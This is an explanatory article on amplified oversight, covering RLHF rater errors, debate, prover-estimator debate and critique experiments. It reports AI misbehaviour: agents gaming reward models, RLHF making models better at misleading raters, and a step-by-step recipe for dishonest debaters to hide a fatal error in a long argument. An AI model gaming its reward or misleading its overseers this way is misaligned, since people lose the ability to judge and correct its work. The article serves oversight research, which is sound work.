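# Amplified oversight: training AI models so that people can check their work

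## What amplified oversight is and the argument for it

Amplified oversight is the use of AI to help people judge the outputs of AI systems, including outputs they could not judge reliably alone. Code review is a simple example of where people need this help. A reviewer might have half an hour to rate a 900-line program that a language model wrote to merge two lists of customer records. The program runs, its comments are tidy, and it produces the right results on the test data. But when two records have the same timestamp, it silently drops one. The reviewer misses the error and rates the program highly.

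Developers use such marks to train the model as well as to decide whether to use a program, so the harm can go beyond one bug. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to each of many requests.
2. Human raters score the answers, or say which of two they prefer.
3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. In the common version it gives each answer a number, r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B), and fitting brings these predictions as close as possible to what the raters chose.
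4. Developers adjust the first model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its answers earn higher numbers from the reward model.

The reward model saves labour because reinforcement learning takes far too many trials for a person to rate each one, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The method can also train a model past its raters' skill, because a rater only needs to know how to tell a good program from a bad one, not how to write it.

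The four steps can train the model to write programs with this bug. Suppose the model writes two versions of the program. Version A handles equal timestamps correctly but needs an awkward extra block of code. Version B leaves the block out and reads more cleanly. Raters who overlook the bug prefer B six times in ten. The reward model will then score B above A by about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4), and reinforcement learning will move the model towards programs like B. The reward model predicts the ratings accurately, but the ratings are wrong. Hiring more raters would not help much, because averaging over many ratings reduces the effect of careless mistakes but doesn't correct an error that most raters make.

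Leike and colleagues report a case where the damage was easy to see because the task, an Atari game, had a true score. Researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed. Fresh ratings during training let people close such loopholes as the agent finds them, but only if they can see them. A reviewer who missed the dropped record in the first program may well miss it in the thousandth. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) feared that a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might keep up "fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Experimenters have since found that RLHF can make language models better at misleading raters. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity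 for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe a milder form of the problem that involves no manipulation: raters work under time pressure and their errors pass into the system, so training comes to favour behaviour that looks good over behaviour that is good.

Raters can also mistake good answers for bad ones. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Move 37 by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Even Go experts did not realise how good the move was when AlphaGo played it. A rater who misjudged it in the same way might have trained the program not to play it. The verification gap, the difference between what a model can produce and what its checker can reliably judge, can therefore lead raters to reject good answers as well as accept bad ones.

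### The term and its place in Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines amplified oversight more exactly. The goal is feedback on a single input and output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for producing the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

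Nobody meets that standard, but designers can aim for it. A method succeeds to the extent that it brings the verdict of a real reviewer, who has half an hour and only partly understands the code, closer to the ideal reviewer's. The two conditions address different failings. A reviewer may not know a fact that shaped the output, such as that the program treats timestamps as unique, or may see every relevant line but lack the time or patience to work out what follows from them.

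Shah and colleagues use the example of a model that writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the contract does what the client wanted, so even one rating would cost too much. A second model, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether they defeat the client's purpose.

Most of the field calls amplified oversight "scalable oversight". Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, avoid that term because their work does not necessarily include scaling to large numbers of situations, as monitoring does. The older term has also had more than one meaning. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making effective use of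 limited human oversight in training, when people have too little time to check everything. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, were concerned with people's ability instead, and used the term for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In episode 45 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Samuel Albanie, who helped write the plan, about the choice of words, and Albanie placed Google DeepMind's usage close to Bowman's.

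Three training methods proposed in 2018 address this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue over a question and a human judge picks the winner, so each model gains by exposing the other's errors. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the model then trains on the combined answer. In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, models that have learned simpler tasks help a person rate a model that is learning a harder one.

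Shah and colleagues sort the risks from AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Amplified oversight is part of their defence against misalignment, which they define as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They want first to train a model that is not misaligned. Developers use amplified oversight to get ratings that distinguish good behaviour from bad, train the model on those ratings, and widen the range of training cases so that the good behaviour holds up in unfamiliar situations. In case this fails, Shah and colleagues also treat the model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on its access. Albanie told Filan that good oversight is likely to be "extraordinarily expensive", so developers will need to get as much training as they can out of each rating. To limit the expense of monitoring, a cheap system screens everything and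 passes only the suspicious cases to more capable monitors, including amplified oversight.

Perfect ratings would address specification gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in the reward that its designers gave it, but the system might still pursue the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. Shah and colleagues call this second failure goal misgeneralisation and leave it to other parts of the plan.

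Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still call the plan the best place to read their team's overall vision. They state the aim of amplified oversight more plainly, as letting weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. Most of the team's effort in this area goes into experiments on debate that it has not yet published. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. This is weak evidence about what laboratories do, since they publish only part of their work, but it means that the public case for the approach rests on argument and experiment, without a track record.

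### Helping the checker, or making the work easier to check

Developers can help a reviewer catch the dropped record in two ways. They can have a second model write a critique, which is a statement of a specific flaw ("if two records share a timestamp, line 412 keeps only one"), or supply evidence, such as a test that makes the record disappear. They can also train the model that writes the program to produce code whose correctness a reviewer can follow, with the merging rule in one place and each step small enough to check, so that the reviewer can see an omission.

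A critic, a model that writes critiques, can review output from any source, including code written by a person, and does not change the output. But every review requires another model run, and the reviewer has to judge two texts instead of one. Training a model to produce clear output makes every later check less work. It probably also lowers quality, since the clearest program may not be the best one the model could have written.

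Google DeepMind's plan puts critiques and debate under amplified oversight. The closest it comes to training for clear output is having a system produce explanations of its actions that people approve of. It puts this under "safer design patterns", a group of choices that may improve safety but have drawbacks elsewhere. The division matters little for the argument, because both approaches assume that a person who cannot judge the whole of a system's work unaided can judge something smaller or plainer. Some researchers do not rely on this assumption. They accept flawed ratings and look for ways to train a strong model to generalise well from them, an approach called weak-to-strong generalisation. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about improving the ratings, because nobody yet has a good theory of how to steer such generalisation.

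### The argument in five premises

The argument for amplified oversight, in either form, has five premises. Each can be more or less true, and may hold for computer code but fail for, say, economic policy.

1. Judging a specific objection, or a clear solution, is easier than judging the answer unaided.
2. Models can put into words the flaws they detect.
3. Training can reward help that is true over help that is merely convincing.
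4. People judge better with the help than without it.
5. Results from experiments with stand-ins carry over to systems stronger than people.

Leike and colleagues based their proposal on a premise closely related to the opening one, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They make an exception for bare yes-or-no answers, which give a rater nothing to inspect and so may be as hard to judge as the question is to answer. They argue that the advantage returns if the rater can also ask for an explanation. An objection helps in a similar way with a long answer, because a reviewer who is told of a problem with timestamps at line 412 can check it in minutes, while checking the whole program would take days. But objections can themselves be hard to judge. Irving and colleagues anticipated that objections could have flaws of their own, which someone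 would then have to point out. If that were usual, a critique would give the reviewer a second document they could not assess, and they would have to choose which model to trust. Even when objections are easy to judge, one sound objection is enough to reject the program, but a series of failed objections is good evidence for the program only if the critic would have found a real flaw.

A model may be able to detect a flaw without being able to explain it. Shah and colleagues expect that some outputs will rest on statistical patterns across a large body of data, or on concepts that have no short description in ordinary language. A doctor's sense that a patient looks ill, before the doctor can name a symptom, is perhaps a human parallel. If such cases were common, reviewers would often get at most a verdict of "flawed" that they could not check, and the critiques they did receive would cover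 only the flaws that are easier to explain. Training a model to produce clear output requires a similar ability, because the model has to lay out in several steps what it might otherwise do in one. If models lacked this ability, researchers would have to find the reasons another way. The obvious candidate is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but Shah and colleagues judged in 2025 that it was not yet ready for such work.

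Rewarding true help is hard because training a critic brings back the problem the critic is meant to solve. If raters reward the critiques they find persuasive, RLHF will yield persuasive critiques, true or not, by the same four steps that favoured the buggy program. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters who are tired or lack expertise may assume that longer is better, and a reward model can learn that rule. They warn that simply having models explain each output in terms people understand might bring "convincing, but bad-faith explanations". The quality of the help therefore depends heavily on the rules of the training game. Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they leave it to experiments to determine where that is true. Where it is false, help may be worse than none, since the reviewer approves the same bad program with more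 confidence. Mistakes might also grow from round to round if each generation of assistants helps to train the next, though Leike and colleagues left open whether they would accumulate or die away.

A correct critique doesn't help if the reviewer ignores it, and a reviewer may stop checking an assistant that is usually right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that some kinds of help led raters to rely on the model too much, and Shi and colleagues found that assisted raters corrected the model's errors less often. If people with help judged no better than the model alone, developers could let models rate models without losing accuracy. But Shah and colleagues keep people in the process to make sure that the ratings express human values.

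Researchers can test this only where they have ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on the checker under test. They will often lack one for systems stronger than every expert, so they simulate the situation by hiding part of the information from the judge or using a weaker model as the judge. Shah and colleagues see drawbacks in both. Hiding information does not weaken a person's reasoning, whereas future overseers may face systems that reason and persuade better than they do. A weak model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Developers might therefore reject a sound method because the judge in the experiment was a poor substitute for a person. Worse, they might accept a method that works at every gap between judge and system that researchers can simulate but fails at a wider one, with no expert able to notice. To address this risk, Shah and colleagues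 rely on their expectation that AI capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. If they are right, developers can retest the method at each step and find its faulty assumptions while the gap is still small.

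## When checking is easier than doing

The argument for amplified oversight assumes that people can judge a specific objection or a clear solution more easily than they can judge an answer without help. Researchers often support this assumption with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### The analogy with complexity theory

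In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver gets a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and has to choose values that make every clause true. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 possible choices, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every such puzzle. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the clauses, and the checker can reject it at the first false one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used 3-SAT to test how well language models write critiques, where a correct critique names a clause that the proposed solution makes false.

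Theorists count a method as quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Most theorists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it. The theoretical gap between solving and checking narrowed in October 2026, when Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gave a method that, on large enough puzzles, beats the exponential running time many theorists had assumed unavoidable. This probably changes little in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that a comparable algorithm from OpenAI still amounts to exhaustive search on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory.

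Saunders and colleagues apply these classes to training by comparing a person to a quick computer and a model to an unlimited one. If people train the model by showing it solutions, it can learn to solve only problems in P, because people have to solve them first. If people rate its solutions instead, it can learn to solve problems in NP. Adding a critic extends the range further, because the model can look for an answer to which there is no valid objection, and the person only has to recognise a valid objection when shown one. Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with many rounds would reach PSPACE, which is probably much larger than NP.

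Debate resembles an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover that it has no reason to trust. The prover has to make narrower and narrower claims until one is small enough to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work in code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and a second model objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library, so the human judge now only has to look up a version number.

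The analogy shows that checking can be far easier than finding, but not which real tasks are like this. A clause in a puzzle is either true or false, whereas two careful people may disagree about whether a paragraph is misleading. The theorems also carry over imperfectly to human judges. A famous result shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a quick verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result need not hold when the computation includes calls to a "black box" whose workings nobody can inspect, which is how theorists usually model human judgement. The theorem about debate still holds in that case, but it assumes that one of the two models argues for the right answer.

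Whether people can check a model's work also depends on where its advantage over them comes from. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, and that research on oversight should focus on learning instead. A model that is right because it learned from millions of examples may have nothing like a satisfying assignment for people to check.

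### Finding a flaw, confirming a flaw, ruling flaws out

"Checking" can mean finding a flaw, confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out, or confirming that there is no flaw. The program that merges customer records but drops one when two share a timestamp shows how much these jobs differ.

To find the bug unaided, the reviewer has to think of equal timestamps out of everything that could go wrong. Once a critic has pointed to line 412, the reviewer only has to make two records with equal timestamps, run the program and count the records in the output. This doesn't require trusting the critic or understanding the other 899 lines. Saunders and colleagues rely on this difference when they say that verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

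If the developer repairs line 412, the reviewer knows that this bug is gone, but knows little more than before about how the program handles empty lists, accented names or dates in the wrong format. To confirm that the program has no flaw, the reviewer would have to know that it works on every possible pair of lists. A critique supplies one counterexample, which can refute a general claim but can't establish one. Logic puzzles have the same asymmetry. One assignment that works proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every unsolvable puzzle that it has no solution.

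A critic's silence is still some evidence that a program is sound, and its strength depends on how many real flaws the critic finds. Suppose half of all such programs contain a serious bug and the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic finds 80% of the bugs, a program that passes still has a one in six chance of containing one. If it finds only 20%, the chance is four in nine, close to the one in two chance before the review. The critic's detection rate may also fall during training. A model that is rewarded whenever the critic stays silent has an incentive to produce the kinds of bug that the critic misses, so a rate measured on last month's programs could be too high for this month's.

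A clear solution can bring the reviewer closer to ruling out flaws if it is short enough to read in full. If a program consists of twenty short steps and the reviewer can check them all, the only flaw they could still miss is a mistake about what the program should do. A formal proof can do the same for much larger programs, given an exact specification.

### Objections that are as hard to judge as the answer

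For some tasks, even a specific objection does little to help a reviewer check the answer. Saunders and colleagues give climate change as an example. Suppose a model recommends a carbon tax, and a critic objects that the tax would slow growth more than the plan assumes. To judge the objection, an official needs a long-range economic forecast. That forecast depends on how much damage a warmer climate will do, which was part of the original problem. Each supporting question is about as hard as the one it was supposed to settle, so the official may never reach one that is easy to check.

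The premise may still hold for parts of such a task. If the plan counts the same tax revenue twice, a critic can point to the two lines and the official can confirm the error with a calculator. But a review that catches only this kind of mistake favours plans with correct arithmetic, whether or not they are good policy.

Other flaws can't be seen in the answer. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that carries out a social science research project. The model shouldn't calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build its analysis around the most surprising one, but its instructions may not mention this. If the model does so anyway, every sentence in the finished paper could still be true, so a critic who saw only the paper couldn't point to a false line. Access to the model's working notes would make the problem easy to expose.

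### Obfuscated arguments

Long arguments cause a different difficulty, because a reviewer who can judge every step may still be unable to judge the whole. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which people played the debaters and the judge. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to exploit the rules, the researchers changed them. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that could not know how the debate had continued. However, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and the researchers found no rule change that fixed this.

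If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be sound, and each is independently 99.9% likely to be, it holds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If exactly one step is faulty, a judge who checks a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Checking 100 different steps raises the chance to 1 in 10, and the judge would have to check 500 for an even chance. A dishonest argument with one faulty step therefore looks almost identical to an honest one of the same length, because almost every step the judge could check is right.

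Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments.

1. Start with the answer to be defended, true or not.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has roughly an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat many times.

The debater ends up either defending something true or having gathered enough false claims to support almost anything. It doesn't need to know which claims are false, so it could not reveal the error even if it answered questions honestly.

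An honest critic may be in the same position, because people and models often learn that a conclusion is wrong in a way unrelated to the argument for it. For example, a standard test quickly shows that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which, for every choice of X, could find the factors by trying different values of X, and so solve a problem that much of modern encryption relies on being hard.

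The honest debater can present the primality test instead. The dishonest debater then replies that some step in the test's proof must be wrong, but can't say which. Each debater now claims that the other's long argument contains an error, without being able to locate it. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They found no such clue in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two debates that they mapped out, less than half of the argument contained around 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

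This weakens the premise even for tasks in which every step is simple. A critic who must name a specific flaw cannot object to an obfuscated argument, and if the critic is allowed to say "there is an error somewhere", the reviewer cannot confirm it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges should trust only arguments short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless many steps fail. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before they could rely on debate to show that a system is safe.

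### Prover-estimator debate

An earlier protocol avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out their whole argument in a form that a person could judge, but this loses most of the savings. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that keeps the savings and doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that the claim is true. Each round goes as follows.

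1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A neutral program draws one combination at random according to those probabilities, works out what it implies for the claim, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the difference lies in the direction it named and loses if it lies in the other. The estimator receives the opposite amount.
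5. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw. The stakes rise with each round, so an estimator that lies early and changes its answer later loses more than it gained.

Suppose the prover offers the argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and splits it into ten blocks of 100. Neither model can locate the error. The estimator rates the conclusion as false and gives each block a one in ten chance of containing the error. These estimates are consistent because a single bad block makes the argument fail. The prover picks a block and splits it into ten groups of ten steps, and the estimator gives each group a one in 100 chance of containing the error. The prover then splits one group into its ten steps, which each get a one in 1,000 chance. Whichever step the prover picks is almost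 certainly sound, but the estimator has already rated it 99.9% likely to be sound, so the prover gets almost no reward. Under the older rules, the opponent would have had to choose the part containing the error at every split.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. An honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims, and whose argument is "stable", gets at least a certain minimum payoff on average, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator can limit the average payoff to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so the prover has an incentive to be right. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, though the proof limits how much more. When a claim is split into q subclaims, that limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), about a billion when q is ten, so the guarantee is realistic only when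 there are few subclaims.

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. To remove the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to change from favourable to unfavourable. The conclusion is therefore certain to fail only if the subclaims about the favourable studies have, on average, at least a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In the chain of 1,000 steps, the conclusion can be certain to fail even if each step has only a one in a thousand chance of being the faulty one, so ρ is 1,000.

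An honest prover loses when it has only an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, because the protocol rejects such arguments whether they are true or false. Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it solved the examples from 2020. The difficulty was to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and a judge who rejects both has not done so. Rejecting both would rule out most proofs, for instance, because every step in a proof has to be correct. Barnes also said the problem might be rarer than the physics debates suggested, since the honest debaters could perhaps have built more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with this assessment, and told another commenter that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, and that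 a much stronger prover could probably win with arguments the estimator cannot answer. That limits how far a weaker critic could use the method to check a stronger model.

The 2025 version's definition of stability led to an error in its main theorem. Three new co-authors found and repaired the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then produced a simpler protocol, which Li and colleagues published that October. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent draws a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

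If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, it loses, because a single bad paper would overturn the majority. If it says 66 of 99, and most of the 99 papers do not in fact support the claim, a paper drawn at random from the 66 will fail to support it at least a quarter of the time. With three such levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 debates expose it with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean judging some 970,000 items. The new guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

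Li and colleagues also prove that the method has little room to improve. If a protocol can only question human judges, without using knowledge of how they reach their verdicts, the number of questions it needs grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. For the chain of 1,000 steps, that is about 1,000 questions, the same as checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for arguments that depend on every step, and prover-estimator debate for those that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

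Guan and colleagues drop a different assumption, that at least one of the models is truthful. Building on *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), their verifier saves the state of a single model and restores it before each new question, so the model cannot adjust its answers based on earlier questions. In one experiment, a simple image classifier stood in for the human judge. The verifier queried it a median of about 76 times, where the largest computation would have taken 67 million queries. This method also works only if the result would stay the same despite some wrong answers from the judge, so it does not help with the long chain either.

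Whether models can learn to play these games is a separate question. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) as prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the corresponding prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they should have supported. Guan and Hou do not consider this a refutation. They kept the debates short because of limits on text length and running time, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

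## Finding a flaw in one's own answer and explaining it

A person who can judge a specific objection still needs someone to raise it. The most capable model has no stronger model to review it, so its critic will often be the same model or a similar one. That critic has to detect a flaw and then describe it well enough for a person to confirm it. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested both abilities in 2022. The models they used are long out of date, but the team developed a way to compare the two abilities on one scale.

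### One model, five jobs

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a short story. In one story, the narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and then thanks "Minecraft Steve". A summary wrongly placed this story in a medieval kingdom, when it takes place in a video game. The researchers trained each model to do five jobs with material like this.

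1. Answer: write the summary.
2. Detect: say whether a summary has a flaw.
3. Critique: describe a flaw, such as the missing video game.
4. Rate: say whether a critique is valid and helpful.
5. Refine: write a better summary, with or without a critique to work from.

Contractors supplied examples of each job, and the models learned to imitate them without reinforcement learning. For the yes-or-no jobs, the researchers used the probability the model assigned to "yes" instead of its one-word answer. This gave every summary a flaw score between 0 and 1, and every critique a helpfulness score.

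Training one model on all five jobs allows a fair test of self-critique. A separate critic that was stronger or weaker than the writer could find flaws the writer couldn't notice, or miss ones it would have spotted. When the same model does every job, a failure to explain a flaw it can detect is unlikely to come from a difference in general ability. Saunders and colleagues expected that any mistake the model "knows about" when it answers would also be available when it criticises. This is an assumption, since a model may learn something for one job and fail to use it in another.

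Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which raters found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. But as models got larger, their critiques of their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. This trend was less clear on simpler artificial tasks, and the researchers did not know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to critique. People still wrote much more helpful critiques than the best model did.

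### Eight critiques beside each summary

To see whether the critiques helped people, Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage. Some raters worked alone. Others saw eight critiques from the best model, with duplicates removed and ranked by helpfulness score, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the same model, from people writing honest summaries, and from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

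Raters with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone, and gave those summaries an average mark of 4.9 out of seven, compared with 5.6. Both groups took about the same amount of time. Raters changed the wording of only 15% of the critiques they adopted, which suggests either that the critiques were good or that the raters did not examine them closely.

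The planted flaws help distinguish between these explanations. The people who planted the flaws checked whether raters found them and judged whether each of the raters' other objections was valid.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The difference in planted flaws found is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of objections that were valid barely changed, so the critiques did not make raters noticeably less discerning. But because raters with critiques made more objections overall, they made more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23. Even with the critiques, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

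Saunders and colleagues had no objective way to decide whether a summary was good or a critique was right. Two raters comparing the same critiques agreed only about 75% of the time. Some of the extra flaws were also trivial. In one sample, all five of the model's critiques of a summary about American human rights policy were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and two proposed a wrong correction. The task was easy enough that raters needed at most ten minutes and could do it without help, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people cannot judge alone. The critic had learned from contractors in the same pool as the raters, and the researchers describe the effect as helping raters to be more careful. A model trained only to imitate contractors is unlikely to raise an objection that none of them would have thought of, though OpenAI later used reinforcement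 learning to train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code.

In a less successful trial that was closer to how RLHF works, raters compared two summaries, and the researchers checked each choice against the view of five other raters. Critiques written by people made the choices measurably more accurate, but the difference made by the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

### The gaps between generating, detecting and explaining

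A model that can detect a flaw but not describe it gives a reviewer little to check. Saunders and colleagues compared three quantities to measure how often this happens.

- **Generator:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminator:** the average quality when the model writes two answers and the one with the lower flaw score is kept.
- **Critique:** the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid objection is kept.

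The generator-discriminator gap is how much better the flaw scores do than a single answer, and the generator-critique gap is how much better the critiques do than a single answer. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between these two improvements. Each comparison is between two answers to the same question, so a discriminator cannot do well merely by recognising that a question is hard.

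In an invented example, a model answers 60% of questions correctly and writes two independent answers to each. Both are right in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and both are wrong in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In the other 48%, one is right and one is wrong, and the choice between them matters only in these mixed cases. A perfect chooser would reach 84% (36 + 48), while a coin toss would stay at 60% (36 + 24). Suppose that choosing by flaw score gives 75%, with the right answer picked in 39 of the 48 mixed cases, and that choosing by critique gives 70%, or 34 of the 48. The generator-discriminator gap is then 15 points, the generator-critique gap 10 points, and the discriminator-critique gap 5 points. On balance, in 5% of cases, the model's score favours the right answer but its critiques do not lead a person to it. The 84% ceiling assumes that all questions are equally hard. If the model gets some right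 every time and others wrong every time, there are fewer mixed cases and less to gain from choosing.

In the measurements, both flaw scores and critiques gave better results than a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, the discriminator-critique gap was positive and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models explained more flaws, but they also detected more.

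The result varied across artificial tasks that a program could mark. The gap was positive for 3-SAT puzzles but negative for adding six-digit numbers and answering questions about a text. On those two tasks, critiques led to better choices than flaw scores did. The gap may have shrunk as models got larger on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend was the opposite for questions about a text.

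The gap can be negative because the critic gets help that the discriminator doesn't. For example, the critic can guess that the third digit of a sum is wrong, and the checker will confirm or reject the guess. This is a real advantage of having a checker, but it means that the gap can understate how much a model detects but can't explain. The gap can also overstate it. A discriminator might give a summary a high flaw score because it recognises the style of a contractor whose summaries are often poor, without having detected any particular flaw to explain. A critic that withheld flaws it could describe would also produce a gap, though nothing in this training rewarded withholding them.

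In another comparison, Saunders and colleagues had the model tell an honest summary from a deliberately misleading one by the same person, so the right choice did not depend on raters finding flaws. The model's direct flaw score identified the honest summary more accurately than the helpfulness score of its best critique, no matter how many critiques it wrote. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness score was higher for small, easily confirmed objections than for serious ones.

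Saunders and colleagues give a reason not to train on verdicts, even if they are more accurate than critiques. Suppose no human expert has discovered a common security hole. People will label programs that contain it as secure, and a discriminator trained on their labels will learn to do the same. A critic trained to raise objections that people can confirm might still point out the hole, because a person could recognise it once shown.

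### Detection without explanation in later models

*RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for counting a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer was correct. A critic can correctly say that a solution is wrong but give a worthless reason. The benchmark's scores therefore measure detection rather than explanation, and a reviewer who relied on them would overestimate how useful the critic's explanations were.

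More direct evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before giving a final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the working of four small open models. After they inserted "3 + 4 = 6" in one case, the model carried the error through to a result of $20, then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning the error. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family did this on 55% to 78% of a set of school-level problems and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected 43% of the errors, and 82% on a harder set.

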